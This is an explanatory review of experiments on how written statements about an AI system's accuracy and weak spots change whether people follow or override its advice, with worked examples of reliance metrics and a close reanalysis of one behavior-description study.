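# Written descriptions of AI behavior and limitations, and their measured effect on user reliance

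## What reliance is and how studies measure it

Companies that build AI systems tell users in writing that these systems make mistakes, in anything from one line under a chat window to a technical document of many pages. These texts are meant to help readers judge when to accept the AI's output and when to set it aside. Whether they succeed depends on how they affect reliance, which means letting an AI's output decide or shift one's own answer.

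Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ran a typical experiment in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid online workers. Participants labeled a review, saw a message such as "the AI predicts that the review is fake", and could then keep or change their label. After that message, a participant who had answered "genuine" should change her answer if the review is fake and keep it if the review is genuine. She can't easily tell which is the case, because the task is hard enough that people working alone got only about 55% right, little better than chance.

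### Trust, reliance and related terms

Participants over-rely on an AI when they follow its wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. They override the AI when they reject its output and give a different answer, which may be a good or bad decision. They rely on it appropriately when they follow advice that is better than their own answer and otherwise keep their own answer.

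Trust is an attitude, which experimenters usually measure with a questionnaire, whereas they can observe reliance directly in the answers people give. Schemmer and colleagues use a definition of trust that the automation researchers Lee and See gave in 2004, the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust and reliance don't always go together. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and turn down one particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

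Checking is often a step between doubting an answer and rejecting it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which AI systems gave people false information. It separates skepticism (recognizing that a response may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance. Someone can be skeptical and never check, or check and miss the error. Nearly all the reviewed studies measured reliance, but few measured skepticism, so when a warning has no effect, it is often hard to tell whether readers never doubted the answer or doubted it and followed it anyway.

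To rely on an AI appropriately, a user needs some idea of when it errs, called a mental model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, observed people forming one in a game about spotting defective objects on an assembly line, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and overriding Marvin earned and cost nothing. For one participant, Marvin erred on every small circle. She learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before learning to override it on those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, she treated all small circles alike. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. A written note that Marvin fails on small circles could, in principle, have given her the same mental model at the start.

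The hoped-for result is complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that it can fail in two ways. People may follow the AI when it is wrong and override it when it is right. Or complementarity may not have been possible, because one party is much more accurate than the other and they tend to err on the same cases. Then even ideal choices about when to follow the AI would gain nothing, so a better-informed user would not help.

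### Advice at once, or after a first answer

Experimenters set up the choice in one of two ways. In the concurrent design, the person sees the case and the AI's advice together and answers once. In the sequential design, the person answers, sees the advice and answers again, as in the hotel-review task. The sequential design comes from psychological research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. The "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" gives an opinion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty used the sequential design and four used the concurrent one, so some used both.

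Recording a participant's answer before she sees the AI's advice lets the experimenter see every change she makes and whether it improved her answer. In a concurrent study, which has no first answer, a participant who gives the same label as the AI may have followed it or may have reached that label on her own, so the experimenter can't tell how often the AI changed someone's mind. A concurrent study can still show how often people end up agreeing with wrong advice, and whether one group makes better final decisions than another.

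The drawback is that answering first changes behavior. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Lungren and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders in radiology. Participants who had to register a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right, and found the advice less useful. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. Participants who had ChatGPT's help available from the start scored 48.8% on average. Those who could first try each puzzle alone scored 38.5% on that first try and 66.7% in the end, and they asked for help about twice as often. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so following them could only help, and the experiment did not test whether participants would have caught an error.

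Schoeffer and colleagues note that many decisions in daily use involve no independent first answer. An over-reliance rate from a sequential study is therefore a poor forecast of the rate in daily use. Comparisons between two groups that worked in the same order are more reliable.

### The formulas

For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves from the first estimate toward the AI's:

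weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's. If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, sees an AI estimate of 600 and settles on 550, their weight of advice is 150 ÷ 200, or 0.75. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports an average of 0.51, so participants moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate on average.

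The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the divisor is zero, and the pathology researchers had to drop such cases. When the two are close, the formula can give extreme values. In an experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), a shift from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544 produced a weight of −69.3, and the researchers discarded values that extreme. They also had to decide how much movement counts as reliance. People relied on the AI in 79.7% of trials if almost any shift toward the advice counts, but in 32.7% if only near-total adoption counts. The formula also doesn't account for whether the advice was good.

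Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures for tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, one for when the AI's advice is right and one for when it is wrong. Both use only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's, because when the answers match, the person doesn't have to choose between them.

relative AI reliance = right switches ÷ all cases in which switching was right

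relative self-reliance = right refusals ÷ all cases in which refusing was right

Low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. Bo and colleagues, who were comparing several ways of presenting a chatbot's advice, combined the two into one number:

appropriate reliance ratio = relative AI reliance ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance)

The ratio is the rate at which people follow correct advice divided by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow the AI at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, so they are not telling good advice from bad. A ratio above 1 means that they follow correct advice at a higher rate.

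Suppose that two groups label reviews, that one of them has read a notice about the AI's errors, and that each group disagrees with the AI 100 times. These counts are invented:

| | No notice | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, person switched | 45 | 30 |
| AI right, person refused | 15 | 30 |
| AI wrong, person refused | 24 | 30 |
| AI wrong, person switched | 16 | 10 |
| Right final answers | 69 | 60 |

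Without the notice, switching was right in 60 cases and people switched in 45 of them, so relative AI reliance is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Refusing was right in 40 cases and people refused in 24 of them, so relative self-reliance is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.60. The ratio is 0.75 ÷ (1 − 0.60), or about 1.88. With the notice, relative AI reliance is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.50, relative self-reliance is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, and the ratio is 0.50 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 2.00.

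So the notice reduced over-reliance and raised the ratio, but people made worse decisions. They followed 6 fewer pieces of bad advice, but also 15 fewer pieces of good advice. The ratio doesn't show this because it compares two rates without accounting for the number of cases behind each. Someone who follows 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice also scores 2.00. Studies that report the ratio should therefore also report both rates and the number of right answers.

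Whether a notice helps also depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the rates in the table, the notice would help only if the AI were wrong in more than five of every eight disagreements. Experimenters often show people far more wrong advice than the system would normally give. The AI in the hotel-review task was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on eight, which gave them enough errors to study. With so many errors, a text that only makes people more doubtful will look better than it would in ordinary use.

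Researchers also differ in how they count reliance. When a question has more than two options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out, while Bo and colleagues count refusing the advice as right, because switching gains nothing. Ten of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis take what the reviewers call the traditional view, which counts a wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. Because of these differences, over-reliance rates from different papers are seldom comparable.

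Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to defining appropriate reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. A user who sensibly follows an AI that is right nine times in ten will sometimes follow wrong advice, and the usual definition counts that as over-reliance even if nothing about the case indicated the error. They instead measure the reliance level, the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide lost performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, whatever the overall rate. Written statements about an AI can differ in which of these losses they address.

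### Less trust and less reliance

People's reliance on an AI can change while their trust ratings stay about the same. In the hotel-review experiment, some participants saw only the AI's label, and others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

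People can rate an AI advisor poorly and still follow it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot after reading instructions that said it "may not always be correct". In one condition, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and the students saw the correct answer after each. In a fifth conversation, they still adopted its answer 61% of the time. Asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow this advisor in a real situation, they gave it 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for an advisor that had been right all four times. Some of the 61% is chance, since the last question was one on which the student had been unsure, and the researchers put the rate of switching by luck at about 40%. Adopting the chatbot's answer was also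 not always a mistake, because the study had it argue for the correct answer in about half of the fifth conversations.

A fall in reliance is not evidence of good judgment either. A common measure of overall reliance is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. In the invented table, the switch fraction drops from 61% to 40%, and the decisions get worse. Schoeffer and colleagues make the general argument that, for yes-or-no decisions, the same amount of reliance can produce different levels of accuracy. If an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows it in 7 out of 10, her accuracy can range from 40% to 100%. All ten decisions are right if she overrides exactly the three errors, but only four are right if she overrides three correct recommendations instead.

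If she cannot tell good advice from bad, her expected accuracy with this AI is 30% plus 0.4 times the percentage of advice she follows, so following less advice lowers it. A notice that made her follow 70% of the advice instead of 90%, without helping her see which advice was wrong, would lower her expected accuracy from 66% to 58%.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off of this kind with real participants. Eighty people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. The advice appeared with the photographs in half the trials and only on request in the other half, where participants asked for it about a quarter of the time. When they had to ask, they did worse on pairs the AI judged correctly and somewhat better on pairs it got wrong, though the improvement was not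 statistically significant on its own. Overall accuracy did not change.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers skip reliance measures and test only whether the final accuracy of a person working with AI is higher than that of the person alone. But when the AI is more accurate than the person, final accuracy can rise because people follow the AI more, even if they get no better at spotting its errors.

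### Four kinds of written statement

The written statements that users meet fall into four kinds:

- A behavior description states how the AI performs on a recognizable subgroup of cases, for instance that it is right only 20% of the time on one type of image. A feature that marks cases on which the AI does much worse than usual is a failure condition.
- An accuracy figure states what share of the AI's outputs is correct, which may differ from the share that users observe.
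- A general warning covers the system as a whole, either in a short fixed line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" (a generic disclaimer) or in a longer account of weaknesses that people read before use (a limitation disclosure).
- A model card is a structured document on a model's intended use, test results and limitations, whose first intended readers were mainly developers and other technical people.

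## What general and specific statements can change in principle

A written statement can improve decisions only by changing what a reader does on particular cases. On each case, she can choose the AI's answer or her own, and she should choose the AI's when, given what she knows about the case, it is more likely to be right. The ideal decision-maker described by Guo and colleagues does this by looking at the case and both answers, estimating how likely each answer is to be right, and picking the one with the higher expected payoff.

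If all mistakes are equally bad, the best choice is the answer more likely to be right. If some are worse than others, the AI may need to be much more reliable before it is worth following. In the assembly-line game run by Bansal and colleagues, accepting a recommendation with probability p of being right earned 4p − 16(1 − p) cents on average, and overriding it earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned more than overriding only when p was above 80%.

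An overall accuracy figure gives the reader one value of p for every case, while a behavior description gives her a different value for each kind of case it covers. Lee and See draw a related distinction in *Trust in automation*. In their terms, a person's trust has low functional specificity when it reflects the capabilities of a whole system, and high functional specificity when it reflects those of particular functions or modes. They define calibration as how well the level of trust matches what the system can do. A global statement can correct that level, but it gives no information about where the system is better or worse.

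### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI advises a user on 100 cases. The AI is right on 90% of the 80 ordinary cases and 30% of the 20 failure cases, which share some visible feature, so it is right on 78% overall. The user, working alone, is right on 65% of each kind.

| What the user does | Right on 80 ordinary cases | Right on 20 failure cases | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
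| Always answers alone | 52 | 13 | 65 |
| Always follows the AI | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Follows the AI on a random 70% of cases | 66 | 8 | 74 |
| Follows the AI on ordinary cases only | 72 | 13 | 85 |

A user who knows only the two overall figures, 78% for the AI and 65% for herself, does best by always following the AI, which gets her 78 cases out of 100 right. A general warning such as "this AI can make mistakes" gives her no figure. If it leads her to reject three in ten of the AI's answers at random, she gets about 74 right, fewer than she would without the warning. If she knows the failure condition, she can follow the AI on the 80 ordinary cases, use her own judgment on the other 20, and get 85 right.

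If she and the AI make their mistakes independently, at least one of them is right in about 92 cases. Knowing the condition therefore gives her about half of the possible improvement over always following the AI.

The choice of statement can matter more when mistakes are expensive. With the payoffs from the assembly-line game, a user who always accepted this AI's advice would lose 40 cents over the 100 cases. A user who knew only the 78% figure should therefore never accept it, and would earn nothing. A user who knew the condition could accept it only on the ordinary cases and earn $1.60.

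### What the example assumes

The condition helps this user because she is better than the AI on the failure cases. Cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. If she were right on only 25% of the failure cases, overriding the AI on them would lower her total to 77, and she would do better to ignore the description. The same happens if seeing the AI's wrong answer makes her own judgment worse.

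The general warning does harm only if the AI is more accurate than she is overall. An expert who is right 95% of the time would raise the total from 78 to about 83 by rejecting three answers in ten at random. She would do better still by ignoring the AI, and then knowing the failure condition would not help her.

The example also assumes that she can't tell her strong answers from her weak ones. Suppose instead that she is certain, and right, on 30 cases and guesses between two options on the other 70. She is still right 65% of the time, but an overall figure is now enough for a good strategy, which is to keep the 30 answers she is sure of and follow the AI on the rest. If those 30 are spread evenly over both kinds of case, she gets about 85 right without knowing the failure condition. So an overall figure can help someone choose which cases to follow the AI on if she has some knowledge of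 her own about them.

Her rejections after a general warning may not be random either, because she may notice that an answer contradicts itself or looks implausible. If 15 of her 30 rejections fall on failure cases, far more than chance would give, she gets 79.5 right, slightly better than if she always followed the AI.

Finally, the rates have to be true and up to date. Suppose the developer improves the model so that it is right on 85% of the former failure cases. Always following the model now gives 89% accuracy, but a user who still goes by the old description stays at 85%. For this reason, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, suggest issuing new descriptions along with an updated model.

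### Willingness to follow and telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory distinguishes two things that a statement might change: users' ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice (discrimination), and their tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality (response bias).

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to cases where a person and an AI disagree. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the person follows (her relative AI reliance), and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that she follows (1 minus her relative self-reliance). If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, and the two make mistakes independently, then in a two-option task:

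accuracy = P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − P) × A × hit rate

Here P is the person's accuracy alone and A is the AI's. The three terms cover cases where both are right, cases where the person rightly refuses the advice, and cases where she rightly takes it. The standard measures of discrimination (d′) and bias (c) come from the same two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

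c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person follows correct and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means they tend to accept advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

In the worked example, the user and the AI disagree on about 42 cases. A user who follows the AI at random has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 70%, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.52. A user who knows the failure condition has a hit rate of 92% and a false alarm rate of 36%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of −0.54. The two users are almost equally willing to follow the AI, and do so in 70% and 73% of disagreements. The second user's 11 extra right answers come almost entirely from better discrimination (higher d′).

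*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the same theory to evaluate AI tools, because neither accuracy nor agreement with the AI shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people require.

Which of the two needs to change depends on the task. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and the sorting of book reviews into positive and negative. In the hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so people would have gained a lot by following it more. Honestly telling them that the AI is highly accurate might achieve that. For the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people already had little bias toward or against following the AI. Making them more or less willing to follow it would have helped little, and a large improvement would have required better discrimination.

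Across all ten datasets, every 100 cases included about 21 disagreements where the AI was right and 13 where it was wrong. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the first group and kept their own in 80% of the second, so they ended up right in 17 or 18 of these 34 disagreements. Always adopting the AI's answer would have made them right in 21. A general warning that made people more reluctant to adopt the AI's answer would therefore tend to lower their accuracy.

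People can also follow an AI too often and still have little to gain from a warning. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed a 2021 experiment in which people used an AI to help answer questions from a law-school admission test. The participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Even a warning that reduced their reliance to exactly the ideal rate would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

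### How a general warning can still help

Besides choosing between her own answer and the AI's, a user can often check the AI's answer, for example by opening a cited source or redoing a calculation. Checking adds information that neither answer contained, so a general warning that leads her to check can improve her decisions even though it contains no information about individual cases.

Suppose the warning makes the user in the example check 30 randomly chosen answers instead of rejecting them, and she is right 95% of the time after checking. She then gets about 83 cases right, which is 5 more than if she had accepted every answer. Rejecting 30 at random left her with 4 fewer. If she were right less than 78% of the time after checking, she would do better to accept the AI's answers unchecked.

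Readers may still not check, or may miss the error. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that cited sources help by making checking easier. A fixed warning under a chat window doesn't make checking easier, and in the experiments they reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied.

Knowing a failure condition also makes checking more efficient. If the user has time for only 20 checks, she gets about 81 cases right by checking at random and 91 by checking only the failure cases. A specific statement may therefore help even someone whose unaided judgment on those cases is no better than the AI's.

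### What makes a condition specific enough

Cabrera and colleagues propose that behavior descriptions should be actionable, simple and significant. An actionable description helps the user decide whether to override the AI and what to answer instead. A simple one is short and easy to remember. A significant one concerns errors that are common or have serious consequences, since people who see too many messages start to ignore them.

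The assembly-line game provides some evidence that simpler failure rules help users. Bansal and colleagues found that players earned more when the AI failed on objects with one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Players had to discover the rule from experience, so the effect may be weaker for people who can read the rule, though they would still have to remember and apply it.

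A description can meet these standards on paper and still not help anyone. Four kinds of difficult case show what else it needs.

**The user can't recognize the condition.** Cabrera and colleagues used conditions that anyone could check, such as whether a review had fewer than 50 words or more than three exclamation marks. Many real conditions are harder to see. Bansal and colleagues describe models that use features the user can't see, so cases that the model treats differently look the same to her. A doctor can't act on a warning about patients with a certain trend in their readings if she never sees the readings.

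Recognizing failure cases imperfectly can be worse than not recognizing them at all. In the worked example, the user gains an average of 0.35 right answers for each failure case she correctly spots and loses 0.25 for each ordinary case she mistakes for one. Because there are four times as many ordinary cases, even a low error rate on them adds up. If she spots half of the failure cases but misclassifies a quarter of the ordinary ones, she gets 76.5 right, fewer than if she had always followed the AI. Software that can detect the condition can avoid this problem by showing the description only on the cases it covers.

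**The condition covers most cases.** Suppose the description names a feature shared by all 20 failure cases and 60 ordinary ones. The AI is right on 75% of these 80 cases, which is still better than the user's 65%, so the description gives her no reason to stop following it. If she overrides the AI on the whole group, she gets only 70 right overall. Here, a condition that includes all the failure cases stops justifying an override once it also includes 28 ordinary ones. Overriding helps only when the AI's accuracy within the group is lower than the user's own, not just lower than usual.

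A condition can also be too narrow to matter. One that covered only two of the 20 failure cases would add less than one right answer in 100, and a long list of such conditions would be hard to remember.

"May struggle with complex questions" sounds more specific than "can make mistakes", but it leaves the reader to decide which questions are complex and how often the AI fails on them. She may well take it to mean the questions she finds hard, where her own answers are weakest. If the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% on these questions and hers is 50%, the warning is true, but she should still follow the AI. Cabrera and colleagues give a much more usable example, an email system described as wrongly flagging marketing emails as spam 53% of the time. From this, the reader learns which emails to check, which way the system errs and how often. The vague warning could still prompt her to check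 some answers, but so could a general one.

When there are only two possible answers, rejecting the AI's answer means giving the other one, which is how Schoeffer and colleagues define an override. Careless overriding then lowers accuracy much more than it did in the worked example, where the user who ignored the AI fell back on her own judgment, which often agreed with the AI's answer. If she instead contradicts the AI on a random 30% of cases, she gets about 61 right, not 74. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a user who follows a 78% accurate AI less than 56% of the time can't beat it, even if she chooses her overrides perfectly.

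On the 20 failure cases, however, the user can gain by contradicting the AI. The AI is right only 30% of the time on these two-option questions, so always giving the opposite answer gets 14 right, one more than the user's own judgment. But she would have to reverse the AI's answer even when she agrees with it, which few people would think to do. A bare accuracy figure leaves it unclear whether she should decide for herself or reverse the answer. Cabrera and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own two-option task, spotting fake reviews. Descriptions of the AI's weak spots did not make people more accurate on the reviews concerned.

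If the AI is right on half of such cases, its answer carries no information, and the user must rely on her own judgment or check the answer. With more than two options, knowing that the AI is probably wrong still leaves several answers to choose from. A description that names the usual mistake then helps. In another of Cabrera and colleagues' examples, an image-captioning system often describes mountain climbing as skiing.

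## Behavior descriptions tested in three classification tasks

Cabrera and colleagues tested behavior descriptions on online workers who labeled hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. Some worked alone. The others had an AI that was nearly always right on most items and usually wrong on two kinds, and half of these people saw a sentence about its accuracy whenever one of those two kinds came up. In two of the three tasks, people who saw the sentences were more accurate overall than people who worked alone. They were not significantly more accurate in any task than people who had the same AI without the sentences.

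### Descriptions and explanations

For Cabrera and colleagues, a behavior description can give an accuracy figure, report a common pattern in the output, such as an image-captioning system's run-on sentences, or identify cases where the AI does much better than people. Their experiment tested only descriptions of the AI's weak spots.

The proposal builds on design researcher Don Norman's account of mental models, in which designers build a system from their own idea of how it works and users form another idea by using it. An AI model doesn't fit this account well, because it learns its behavior from data and even its developers have to test it to find out what it does. Developers commonly measure its accuracy on separate slices of a dataset. Cabrera and colleagues suggest sharing the results with users. They think quality-assurance staff and subject specialists could also write descriptions,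 and users could report failures and vote on them.

Many researchers had instead tried to help users by explaining the AI's outputs. An explanation gives the reason for a particular answer, while a behavior description states what the AI tends to do on cases of that kind. If the AI labels a hotel review as fake, an explanation might highlight the words that counted most toward the label, but the user still has to judge whether those words are good evidence. A behavior description might state that the AI is right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, without explaining why.

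Cabrera and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations helped little or did harm, in some cases because people followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong. They suggest that an interface could show both explanations and behavior descriptions. None of their participants saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show which works better.

Cabrera and colleagues wrote their descriptions to be actionable, simple and significant. They base the case for simplicity on the assembly-line game and on an experiment in which people who saw more detail about a model became worse at spotting its errors. They did not test the three principles, which would have required comparing descriptions that follow them with descriptions that don't.

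### The experiment

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid each person $2 for about 15 minutes, with no bonus for accuracy. Each participant labeled 30 items in one task and under one condition, which made nine groups of 25:

- In the no-AI condition, participants labeled the items alone.
- In the plain-AI condition, they saw the AI's answer with each item, after reading that the AI was 90% accurate.
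- In the description condition, they saw the same answers and read the same figure, and on 10 of the 30 items they also saw a sentence about the AI's accuracy on items of that type.

The review task was again to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In the other tasks, participants sorted satellite images into ten types of scene, or photographs of birds into ten species. Each task had two weak groups, on which the AI was usually wrong:

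| Task | AI right 40% of the time | AI right 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The experimenters chose plausible weak groups for each task. For the reviews, they used features that had caused trouble for language models in earlier research. For the satellite images, they used scenes that real classifiers often confuse, and for the birds, they used similar species from the same family.

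The experimenters simulated the AI with mock answers, a method known as "Wizard of Oz", so that every participant saw the same number of errors. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items (95%), two of the five items in one weak group, and one of the five in the other. Its overall accuracy was 22 out of 30, or 73.3%, although participants had read that it was 90% accurate.

Cabrera and colleagues wanted an AI that people would think worth using. They explain that a task with a true accuracy of 90% and two weak groups would have been too long, because ten weak items would have required 120 ordinary ones. They expect the gap between the AI's stated and observed accuracy to have had little effect on their comparisons, because it was the same in both AI conditions.

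The shorter task also raised the possible benefit of a description, because one item in three was a weak case, instead of the one in 13 expected with a 90% accurate AI. The review task had only two possible answers, so a participant could follow the AI on ordinary reviews and give the opposite answer in both weak groups. She would then be right on 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews (87%) without any skill at spotting fakes, which is 13 percentage points better than always following the AI. In a 130-item task with the same ten weak reviews, this strategy would gain only 3 points.

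For the satellite and bird tasks, the sentences had the form "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". Such a sentence gives the reader an alternative answer as well as a reason for doubt. If the AI labels a bird as a red-headed woodpecker, the reader can infer that it is more likely a red-bellied one and look at the photograph again, considering only those two species.

### Overall accuracy

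Cabrera and colleagues removed 13 people who failed an attention check and three who scored below 10%, which leaves 209 participants, but their published test statistics imply 205, about 23 in each of the nine groups.

They show average accuracies mainly in charts, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, gives numbers for two of the tasks. People were right on 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds on their own, and on 69% and 90% with the AI. The figures with the AI appear to come from the description condition, since they fit the published differences between that condition and the no-AI condition.

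| Task | People alone | Test across the three conditions | Descriptions compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | F(2, 64) = 9.18, p < 0.001 | 6 to 22 points higher, p < 0.001 |
| Satellite images | About 90% | F(2, 67) = 0.63, p = 0.534 | No significant difference |
| Birds | 81% | F(2, 65) = 3.98, p = 0.023 | 0 to 16 points higher, p = 0.048 |

The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and p is the probability of differences at least this large if the conditions had no effect. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals.

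In the bird task, people with descriptions achieved complementarity, meaning they did better than either people alone or the AI alone. In the review task they did not, because their 69% accuracy was lower than the AI's.

Descriptions could have improved accuracy only slightly on the satellite images. People alone were right about 90% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If people were equally good at every kind of image, following the AI on the ordinary images and ignoring it on the weak groups would have raised their score only from 27 to 28 out of 30. Groups of 23 people are too small to detect such a difference reliably. Cabrera and colleagues add that participants in the plain-AI condition noticed and fixed the AI's errors in the weak groups without being told. The result therefore shows that a description is of little use to people who already see the errors, and it isn't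 evidence against descriptions in harder tasks.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the description condition and the plain-AI condition in any task. Only this comparison isolates the effect of the descriptions, because the no-AI condition lacks both the AI and the descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues had predicted that people with descriptions would do better than both other groups, and they call the prediction partially supported. The support comes from the comparison with the no-AI group.

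In the review task, the description and plain-AI conditions may not have differed significantly because the groups were small. A difference between two conditions had to be about 8 points to be significant. The description condition was about 14 points above the no-AI condition, and the plain-AI condition was not significantly different from either. The plain-AI condition must therefore lie between them, within about 8 points of each, which puts it roughly 6 to 8 points below the description condition. An advantage of that size would matter in practice, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real one or produce one by chance.

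The bird result is weaker, since its interval begins at zero and its p-value of 0.048 is just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Cabrera and colleagues corrected for comparing several pairs of conditions within a task, but not for running three tasks. Correcting for the number of tasks as well would leave only the review result significant.

### Ordinary items and weak groups

Cabrera and colleagues expected the benefit to come from the weak groups, where people would read that the AI was often wrong and override it. They tested each kind of item separately:

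| Task | 20 ordinary items | Group where the AI was 40% right | Group where the AI was 20% right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel reviews | Both AI conditions beat no AI (F = 11.82, p < 0.001) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Both AI conditions beat no AI (F = 5.34, p = 0.007) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Both AI conditions beat no AI (F = 12.22, p < 0.001) | No significant difference | No AI and descriptions both beat plain AI (F = 6.81, p = 0.002) |

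Of the six weak groups, only the woodpeckers showed the expected effect. People in the plain-AI condition often accepted the wrong species. People who read that the AI confused the two woodpeckers did better, and so did people who had no AI. Participants could tell the birds apart by themselves, but the AI's answer had misled them. The description prevented this without helping them do anything they could not already do alone. This result is the experiment's strongest evidence for descriptions, because it would remain significant after a correction for all nine tests in the table.

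In the review task, by contrast, people in the plain-AI condition were 3 to 24 points more accurate on ordinary reviews than people with no AI (p = 0.007), and people in the description condition were 10 to 31 points more accurate (p < 0.001). The midpoints are 13.5 and 20.5 points. An improvement of 20.5 points on 20 of the 30 reviews adds almost 14 points to overall accuracy, which is nearly all of the description condition's lead over people with no AI.

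The gain thus came mainly from people following the AI more on cases without a description. Most of that increase came from having the AI at all, though, since people who had the AI but no descriptions also did much better on ordinary reviews than people working alone. Descriptions could account for only the remaining 7 points, a difference too small to be significant in groups of this size. On the satellite images, the corresponding difference was about 1 point. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions made people rely more on the AI in every task, which the averages suggest but the statistical tests don't establish.

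They also had to infer reliance from accuracy because they used a concurrent design. This matters little on ordinary items, where the AI was right on 19 of 20, so a more accurate participant must usually have agreed with it more often. It matters more in the groups where the AI was weak. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that a person may rightly decide against using an AI and still answer wrongly because she cannot solve the problem herself. Someone who read that the AI was 20% accurate on that kind of review, ignored its answer and then guessed would be right only about half the time, so her accuracy would understate how well she had used the description.

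People with descriptions got about 21 of the possible 26 right answers. If people alone do equally well on every kind of review, the same figures suggest that those with descriptions were right on about 15 of the 20 ordinary reviews, which had no warning and where the AI was right on 19. They were right on between five and six of the ten others, where contradicting the AI would have given seven. This suggests they lost more by rejecting good advice than by failing to reverse bad advice.

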